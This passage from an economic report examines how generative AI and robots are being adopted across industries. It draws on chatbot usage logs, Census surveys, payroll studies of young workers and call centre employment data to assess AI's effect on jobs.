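In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for about 30 per cent of Claude use but only 4 per cent of American employment. Transport, food preparation and construction account for less of Claude's use than of employment. Use has also become less concentrated, as the ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of traffic on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24 per cent three months earlier, according to The Decoder. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) point out in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that Frey and Osborne had rated many of the jobs that score highest in Microsoft's Copilot logs as relatively safe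 from automation.

Bick and colleagues argue that chatbot logs are a poor guide to occupations. O*NET describes a task by its purpose as well as by the activity, so classifying a conversation correctly requires knowing the user's job, and the software usually lacks that information. If a paralegal drafting a legal document and a nurse writing up a patient's care both ask a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, the software may file both conversations under editing, which O*NET lists as a task mainly for editors. In OpenAI's logs, more than 15 per cent of conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

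The companies' logs make a few generic tasks look far too important. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 per cent of AI use in the logs, but only 22 per cent in the survey. The three sets of logs also differ from one another, and every pairwise correlation among them and the survey is below 0.4. The same problem appears within Anthropic's data. Managers make up 23 per cent of the Claude users who answered the company's survey, but management tasks make up only 4 per cent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for writing, analysis and other work that the software assigns to other occupations.

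The criticism also applies to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories, which rely partly on Anthropic's and Microsoft's logs. It matters less for conclusions about broad activities. For instance, writing was the most common use of AI at work in both OpenAI's logs and earlier rounds of the survey.

Logs can also show how much work AI has not reached. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings imply that language models could in theory do or speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that recorded use of Claude covered only 33 per cent (Fortune, 2026). Another 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, have jobs with no recorded exposure. In Clark's scheme, a restaurant's cooks and dishwashers belong to the same sector as a software company's programmers.

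### Does AI do the task or help with it?

Anthropic also sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task such as translating a document with little further input, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on the task together. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of work on Claude's website was augmentation, down from 57 per cent a year earlier.

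Businesses that connect their own software to Claude use it differently from people on its website. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of the businesses' use as automation, and this use included more coding and office administration. Such automation could explain part of the apparent lag among clerks. If an employer's software sends invoices straight to an AI system, the clerk who used to process them has no AI use to report, so Bick and colleagues' survey would miss the automation.

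Whether AI automates or augments a task also depends on the product. Someone who wants a blog post typically exchanges 13 rounds of messages with Claude in the chat version, but gives a single instruction to Claude Code, which carries out longer jobs by itself. On Anthropic's five-point scale of AI autonomy, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A forecast therefore can't assume that workers in a sector will keep using AI as an assistant just because they do now.

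*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports that 66 per cent of American firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks. This is consistent with the 77 per cent because the survey counts each firm once, and most firms are small, while a few companies that have built Claude into their software can generate a very large number of requests.

The labels "automation" and "augmentation" don't measure displacement. A restaurant owner who asks Claude to translate a menu may never have paid a translator, so no job disappears. A lawyer who drafts contracts with Claude may stop needing a junior colleague, even though every conversation would be labeled augmentation.

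### Which industries use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 firms and asks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the results. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 25.0 per cent in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

The U.S. Census Bureau has twice changed the wording of its question about firms' use of AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was about 12 per cent in September 2025 under the old question and about 30 per cent by February 2026 under the new one. In October 2026, following a presidential order, the Bureau began asking about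 "Super Intelligence" instead. The overall share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent and then recovered, too small a change to show that the new name confused anyone.

Information, professional services, education and finance lead in AI use by a wide margin, according to national figures from the survey's supplement for the winter of 2025–26 in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Manufacturing is in the lower half, and agriculture, transport and construction lag behind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives spring rates of 39.7 per cent in information, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, 21.9 per cent in health and social care and about 14 per cent in retail, against 19.8 per cent for all firms. Wholesale trade was also below average, according to Distribution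 Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

Sectors ranked in a similar order in Europe, though the figures are older. In Eurostat's survey for 2024, 48.7 per cent of firms in information and communication used AI, compared with 30.5 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services and about 6 per cent in construction. The average was 13.5 per cent. The survey covered only firms with at least ten employees and left out farms.

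The order of sectors is more reliable than the levels of AI use, because surveys cover different groups of firms and count different things as use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports a figure of nearly nine in ten from a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp puts the figure at 55.9 per cent, counting only customers that paid for an AI product in a given month.

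An industry's rate is also a poor measure of AI use in its core work. Among firms that use AI, the most common functions are sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and information technology (41 per cent). A furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements raises the rate for manufacturing, even though its production line has not changed. The gap between industries may also narrow. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that workers' use of generative AI is highest in finance and professional services but growing fastest in manufacturing.

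### Where the robots are

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most new robots go to a few industries. Of the 354,000 that China installed in 2025, 72 per cent went to electrical and electronics makers (96,400), car makers (78,900) and metal and machinery firms (78,700), according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

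Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees, can vary widely within a single sector. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it was 1,457 among American car makers in 2021, compared with 274 in American manufacturing as a whole.

Outside factories, robots mostly move things or do one task repeatedly. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. In Western Australia, driverless trucks have carried iron ore at Rio Tinto's mines since 2008, and driverless trains have taken it to port since 2018. Dutch dairy farms began using milking robots in 1992. The cow walks into a stall when she wants to be milked, and a robotic arm finds her teats with sensors and attaches the cups. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70 per cent of large crop farms used self-steering tractors and harvesters in 2023. The driver usually stays in the cab, so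 farms have automated the steering more than the whole job.

Many of these machines, such as welding arms and self-steering tractors, don't use machine learning. The ranking by robot use therefore partly reflects an older kind of automation and may not predict where robots that do use it will spread next.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates how well robots can perform each task in American jobs. Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of working time. Robots can do about three quarters of this work, or 34 per cent of all working time, but mostly in limited settings. The estimate includes tasks that robots can do only in places designed around them, such as assembly lines. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low.

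The price of robots is a bigger obstacle than their abilities. Robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3 per cent of job tasks. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) gives welding as an example. A robot with cameras can weld, but automating the rest of the welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as paying a person. The 0.3 per cent may understate how much work robots have already taken over, because lists of the tasks people do now tend to leave out those that machines took over long ago.

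Anthropic estimates that the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3 per cent a year. After 40 years, a robot would cost roughly 30 per cent of what it costs now. The share will probably reach 10 per cent sooner if recent progress in the tests of physical work continues, because a robot that works twice as fast halves the cost of each task even at the same price. But the forecast is still a good reason not to take a successful demonstration as a sign that employers are about to buy robots.

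### Two rankings side by side

The next table ranks eleven industries by use of AI and by use of robots, where 1 is the highest. Industries that the evidence cannot separate share a range of ranks. The robot ranks are a rough judgement from the counts and examples above, and robots here include self-driving vehicles.

| Industry | Clark's sector | Firms using AI, spring 2026 | Place for AI | Main robots | Place for robots |
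|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tertiary | 39.7% | 1–4 | Hardly any | 8–11 |
| Finance and insurance | Tertiary | 33.9% | 1–4 | Hardly any | 8–11 |
| Professional services | Tertiary | Far above average | 1–4 | Hardly any | 8–11 |
| Education | Tertiary | Far above average | 1–4 | Hardly any | 8–11 |
| Health and social care | Tertiary | 21.9% | 5 | Few | 5–7 |
| Wholesale trade | Tertiary | Below average | 6–8 | Warehouse robots | 2–4 |
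| Retail trade | Tertiary | About 14% | 6–8 | Few | 5–7 |
| Manufacturing | Secondary | In the lower half of industries | 6–8 | Assembly, welding and handling | 1 |
| Agriculture | Primary | Among the lowest | 9–11 | Steering and milking | 2–4 |
| Transport and warehousing | Tertiary | Among the lowest | 9–11 | Warehouse robots, driverless taxis | 2–4 |
| Construction | Secondary | Among the lowest | 9–11 | Few | 5–7 |

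The rankings run in roughly opposite directions. Taking the middle of each range gives a rank correlation of about −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly reversed. This figure is rough, since moving one or two industries in the last column would change it. Construction is the clearest exception, because builders use little of either technology. Much care, cleaning and repair work in the tertiary sector would probably show similarly low use of both if the survey reported it separately.

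These records give little support to the idea that automation follows a single order. Generative AI has spread first through part of the tertiary sector, and farming is among the last to use it. Factories lead in robots, but warehouses have adopted more of them than building sites have. If the sequence claim were true, farms would be ahead of factories in robots, and factories would be ahead of offices in AI. The records fit the claim only in that factories and farms both use more robots than offices do.

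Robots and language models also do different work within the same firm. Anthropic estimates that about 80 per cent of working time is exposed to either robots or language models, and that robots mostly do what language models cannot. A car maker can therefore be far ahead in using robots on its assembly line but behind a bank in using AI in its accounts department. The unexposed fifth of working time involves a lot of contact with people or physical skills that robots lack. This is the best remaining evidence here for the resistance claim, but it applies to particular tasks and reveals little about teaching, law and the other professions on Fourastié's list.

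### Why industries differ

The ranking for AI depends in large part on whether people already did the work on a computer. A bank analyst's data, calculations and report are all on screen, so the analyst can pass any of them straight to a chatbot. A roofer would first have to photograph or describe the roof, and would still have to climb up and fix it. This explanation fits Bick and colleagues' survey, in which data analysis and writing ranked at the top and manual work at the bottom.

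Large firms use AI more, partly because they can spread the cost of setting it up over more work. In the autumn of 2026, 40.7 per cent of American firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine, by Willison's calculation from the Census data. In the very largest information, professional and finance firms, the rate was between 50 and 60 per cent the previous winter. That winter, the 18 per cent of all firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work where it is used. The pattern doesn't hold among the smallest firms, as those with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen.

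*Working with AI*, a November 2026 Anthropic study that shares its title with Microsoft's paper, is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. People there said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. AT&T also had to reorganise work when it automated its telephone exchanges, which took decades. An industry can therefore lead the survey because all its staff have tried a chatbot, while another that redesigns its production slowly ends up automating more.

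Regulation seems to matter more for particular tasks than for whole industries. Finance and health care are heavily regulated, yet both use AI more than average. Within health and social care, nursing and residential homes use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Rules on patient data apply to both, so the more likely reason is that doctors' offices produce a lot of notes, letters and bills, while care home staff spend much of the day washing, feeding and lifting residents.

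Robot adoption depends more on wages, labour shortages and government policy. China accounted for 59 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025, which the federation's president credits to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. In the same year, installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan and rose by 12 per cent in the United States. These countries can all buy much the same machines, so a forecast of where robots will be installed next needs to account for which governments and employers are willing to pay for them.

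## Employment data since generative AI arrived

Since late 2022, American employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has grown almost as fast as employment in other jobs, but employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the exposed jobs. Customer service and secretarial employment has also shrunk. Most of these jobs are in the tertiary sector, which the three-sector model predicts will gain workers. It is hard to say how much of the loss AI caused, because interest rates rose, a pandemic hiring boom ended and hiring slowed across the economy at about the same time.

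### Young workers in American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's records to follow millions of people by age and occupation up to September 2025. It splits occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure ratings. In the most exposed group, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 per cent from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

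Young people in exposed jobs might be more likely to work for struggling firms, which hire fewer people of every kind. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. They found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment for young workers in exposed jobs, the figure that newspapers repeated, and no comparable fall for experienced workers.

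An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extends the records to June 2026 and uses a simpler headline measure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The earlier figure of 16 per cent came from a comparison within firms, so the difference between 16 and 19 does not show how fast the gap grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the within-firm estimates had become more sensitive to how they processed the data.

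The same records show no widespread displacement among workers of all ages combined. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers. Hardly anyone in the exposed jobs seems to have been dismissed. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. If AI caused the gap, it has displaced workers in the sense that fewer people are employed in an occupation, but those affected are mostly applicants who were not hired, and redundancy figures do not include them.

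Growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. The two most exposed groups employed 57 per cent of these young workers in 2022, so an 11 per cent fall there cut the age group's employment by about 6 per cent. Growth elsewhere offset about 4 points of that, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds 1.9 per cent lower. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, men mostly do manual work and women mostly work in cleaning and health care. The overall pattern looks like reallocation, although the published totals do not show whether people who would have become programmers or clerks took the other jobs.

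The losses are largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and smaller or absent where they mostly work on tasks with it. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, but it depends on software that matches chat logs to occupations, usually without information about the user's job.

Pay has hardly responded. Starting salaries for young people in exposed jobs follow no clear pattern, and people of all ages who stayed with one employer got slightly smaller rises if their jobs were exposed. Autor and Thompson's work on expertise suggests that losing simple tasks raises pay and losing difficult ones lowers it, so the two effects could cancel out. Salaries may also be slow to change, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations.

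### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. To test other explanations, they measured how much of the gap remains between occupations that are alike in some other respect. The next table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

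| What the comparison allows for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job suits remote work, judged from its tasks | −17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements that offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and graduates together | −8.0 |

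The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive credit discourages firms from expanding, which hurts young people most. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as building work, tend to have low AI exposure, so controlling for that sensitivity barely changes the results. I would be cautious about this finding, because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect on software companies that had grown on cheap money. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

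Earlier overhiring could explain part of the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the data barely changes the result, so overhiring would have to have affected exposed jobs generally, and to some extent it did. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

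If a hiring boom had just ended, young workers' employment should have returned to its level before the boom. But a firm that hired too many juniors in 2021 had plenty of staff with three years' experience in 2024, and might have hired fewer beginners for a while even without AI. The 2025 version of the study reported that exposure to AI did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models spread, but data covering a longer period make that claim hard to defend.

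**Outsourcing and remote work.** Jobs that can be done from home are easier to send abroad. But the gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to the ADP records and found that AI exposure still mattered. The disagreement probably comes from the difference in data and is unresolved.

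Controlling for education cuts the gap by half, from 18 points to 9, and is the only one of the three controls that makes a large difference. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may have done badly for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But language models are also particularly good at what universities teach from books, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Which estimate is better depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. With all three controls the estimate is 8 points, and the statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be zero.

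The wider job market adds to the difficulty. Official figures reported by the Economic Policy Institute (2026) show that the United States gained an average of 209,000 jobs a month at the end of 2024 and lost about 22,000 a month a year later. When firms stop hiring, new graduates can't get a first job, even though existing workers keep theirs.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero.

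### Studies that find little or no effect

Several studies of whole workforces have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked 2023 and 2024 surveys of chatbot use in 11 exposed Danish occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged them, fared no differently from others, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a couple of per cent. Denmark's records are better than almost any in the United States. But the study mostly covers people who already had jobs, and in the American data the damage appears outside that group. The study's data also come from before most firms could give AI long tasks.

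The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the American mix of occupations is changing and compares the pace with earlier periods, such as the arrival of the internet. Its June 2026 assessment found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), which reviews the literature up to December 2025, describes AI's effect on total employment as "close to null". It also reports that occupations at high risk of automation, such as office work and translation, grew more slowly than others.

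The Pew Research Center's figures appear to contradict the payroll study. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, compares average American employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. Employment fell by about 2.6 per cent in occupations with an exposure score of zero and grew by 9.3 per cent in those with a score of 3.5. Men account for nearly all of that growth, with their employment rising by 17.8 per cent and women's by 0.5 per cent. Both studies can be right, because Pew's comparison starts before the pandemic and so counts the boom in exposed jobs as growth, while averaging three and a half recent years hides any fall within them. Pew's result does rule out a collapse in exposed occupations as a whole.

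If AI were making it harder for beginners to find work, one might expect more unemployed graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the months when graduates enter the market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These results are still compatible with a shortage of particular first jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but is waiting tables counts as employed.

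Workers' own accounts give the smallest numbers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 per cent had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. The 3 per cent who lost jobs were fewer than 40 respondents. The same share of all American workers would be nearly five million people, although American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year. Workers may not know why they lost a job, and they cannot report losing one that an employer decided not to advertise.

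Together, these studies make it very unlikely that large job losses occurred across the economy up to mid-2026. They provide less evidence about entry-level jobs, which most of them don't measure.

### The official figures on 18 occupations

Employment in the 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged fell by only 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, but some of them changed much more. According to Parker's *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*, customer service representatives lost about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8 per cent. Secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices lost about 31,000, and sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing lost nearly 29,000.

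Growth in medical secretaries offset losses elsewhere in the total. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 per cent, the second annual fall in a row. Medical secretaries' typing, filing and appointment booking is much like other secretaries' work, and software can do a good deal of it, but they work for clinics, which keep seeing more patients. This is an example of the reallocation claim within a single type of job, since growing demand in health care has so far outweighed whatever labour AI saves.

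However, these figures are weak evidence about AI. The Bureau chose these occupations because it expected AI to affect them, and several, including secretaries, had been shrinking for decades. The survey pools three years of employers' answers, so it blurs changes from one year to the next. Some of the largest falls Parker reports, such as 26 per cent for credit authorisers and clerks, start in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

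Employers' explanations for job cuts don't help much either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 21,490 job cuts announced in April 2026 that employers attributed to AI, or 26 per cent of the month's total, but blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money that used to pay for them is going to AI. A company can therefore cut staff to pay for data centres without automating any of the work they did.

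### The call centre case

Call centres are a good test of the resistance claim. They belong to the tertiary sector by any definition, and their work is conversation, which assembly lines never automated. They also resemble telephone exchanges, because a large workforce does one well-defined job and employers record almost everything it does.

In a study published in 2025, an AI assistant helped agents at a customer support company resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of problems to resolve needs about 13 per cent fewer agents (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). It would need all of them only if customers brought 15 per cent more problems. Chatbots that answer customers directly can reduce the number of agents further.

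Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs had grown in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while the other jobs kept growing.

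That last comparison helps rule out a general slump in office work, which would have hit both groups. It does not rule out causes specific to call centres, such as the end of the pandemic surge in online shopping and customer complaints. Revelio says only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots. The operators' plans fit an AI explanation better. TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the head of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

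In the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, the industry association says that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million.

| Who is counted | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre workers worldwide (Revelio Labs) | December 2023 to mid-2026 | −5.3% |
| American customer service representatives (official survey) | May 2024 to May 2025 | −4.8% |
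| Philippine contact centre and business process workers (industry association) | 2025 | About +3.7% |

Part of the difference probably comes from measurement. For its American statistics, Revelio Labs estimates employment from more than 100 million online career profiles, reweighted to match the national workforce, according to its *RPLS Methodology*. If it counts call-centre workers abroad in a similar way, its estimates will be less reliable where fewer agents keep a profile. The Philippine figure comes from a body that promotes the industry, includes back-office work as well as calls, and stops at the end of 2025.

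The Philippines may be gaining call-centre jobs while the world total falls, because companies in rich countries can cut their own call centres and send the remaining calls to cheaper ones. AI may encourage this. Fortune cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is now making labour easier to trade across borders in the same way. In Liu's model, too, a small exporter can gain jobs from a technology that destroys them elsewhere. An American agent who lost a job this way would have lost it partly to offshoring and partly to AI, since the work would have gone to a Filipino agent with better software.

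AI can also displace workers abroad. Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with offshore contractors after introducing AI, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Hundreds of jobs were lost, but none appeared as layoffs in the bank's own accounts. National data that covers only domestic employees would show the bank adopting AI without losing jobs.

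The Philippine industry had hoped to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, which would need growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4 per cent a year. Writing in the Straits Times, the economist J.C. Punongbayan reads this partly as a correction of an ambitious target, since growth in 2025 was already 3.7 per cent. He also points to proposals in Washington to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, which could make clients hesitate even if none becomes law.

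High staff turnover hides much of the decline in contact-centre jobs. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts turnover in American contact centres at 30 to 45 per cent a year. A centre with 1,000 agents that stopped replacing leavers would have 700 or fewer after a year without dismissing anyone. American employers still need more than 750,000 replacements a year, so they are hiring even as the number of jobs falls.

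The case damages the resistance claim but does not yet refute it. Machines can converse with customers, and a global industry that had grown for over a decade is shrinking. The contraction is still small compared with the loss of operators' jobs to dial telephones, and people still answer most of the difficult calls.

The reallocation claim fits poorly with Revelio's data on call centre workers who changed jobs. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of them went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved to technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Nearly all these jobs are in the tertiary sector, so the moves would not appear in the sector totals, as with the operators who became typists. Many of the workers went to jobs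 about as exposed to AI as the ones they left.

New demand created by AI is mostly out of reach for call centre workers. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, collected online vacancies that mention AI or data skills in ten countries and found that about three quarters to four fifths were in science, engineering and computing occupations. Searching for such terms will turn up technical jobs, but the vacancies typically require skills, such as Python programming, that call centre work doesn't teach.

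### Employment by sector, 2023 to 2026

In the United States, high-skill services have largely stopped adding jobs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers, employment in information, which includes software publishing, film and telecommunications, peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by about a tenth by early 2026. Employment in professional and business services, which range from law firms to temporary staffing agencies, peaked in 2023 and has drifted down since. Employment in finance has changed little, but manufacturing has also lost jobs.

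Much of the job growth has been in health care and social assistance, which added more than two million jobs between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. In 2025 the rest of the economy lost jobs overall. Hotels and restaurants have added far fewer jobs than health care. They spent much of the period recovering from the pandemic and have grown slowly since.

These figures look like the early peak for high-skill services that Liu's model predicts as AI raises their productivity, but the dates don't fit very well. Information employment began to fall in the month ChatGPT came out, and in the autumn of 2023 fewer than one in twenty American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Something else must have started the decline, most likely high interest rates and the end of the hiring boom. AI may have prolonged it, since technology companies have kept cutting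 jobs after rates began to fall, but the sector totals alone can't separate AI's effect from that of other causes.

Comparing jobs within sectors is more informative. The next table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 from 2022 to 2024, in ADP payroll records and in the Census Bureau's household survey.

| Industry group | Gap in ADP payrolls (points) | Gap in Census survey (points) |
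|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Two independent sources show that employment of young people in exposed jobs has fallen far behind in professional, information and financial services. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explains about half of that gap. Even so, the same exposure score has been associated with a large loss of junior jobs in one part of the tertiary sector and a small loss, or a gain, in another. An average across the whole tertiary sector would show very little change.

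Studies of whole industries fit this picture. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that American sectors with more AI exposure gained employment up to 2024. It also cites Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, who found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers after ChatGPT appeared, though part of the decline may have begun earlier. An industry can do both if it grows by keeping experienced staff and hires fewer beginners.

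AI probably has little to do with the growth in care jobs. An ageing population needs more care, governments and insurers pay for most of it, and clinics were short of staff after the pandemic. This growth fits the reallocation claim, since demand for care keeps rising, but it does not mean that displaced office workers are filling the vacancies. A laid-off claims clerk needs training and a licence to become a nurse, and can quickly become a home care aide only for much lower pay. Young people choosing a first job can shift more easily, and the growth in health care and cleaning jobs among 22- to 25-year-olds suggests that some already have.
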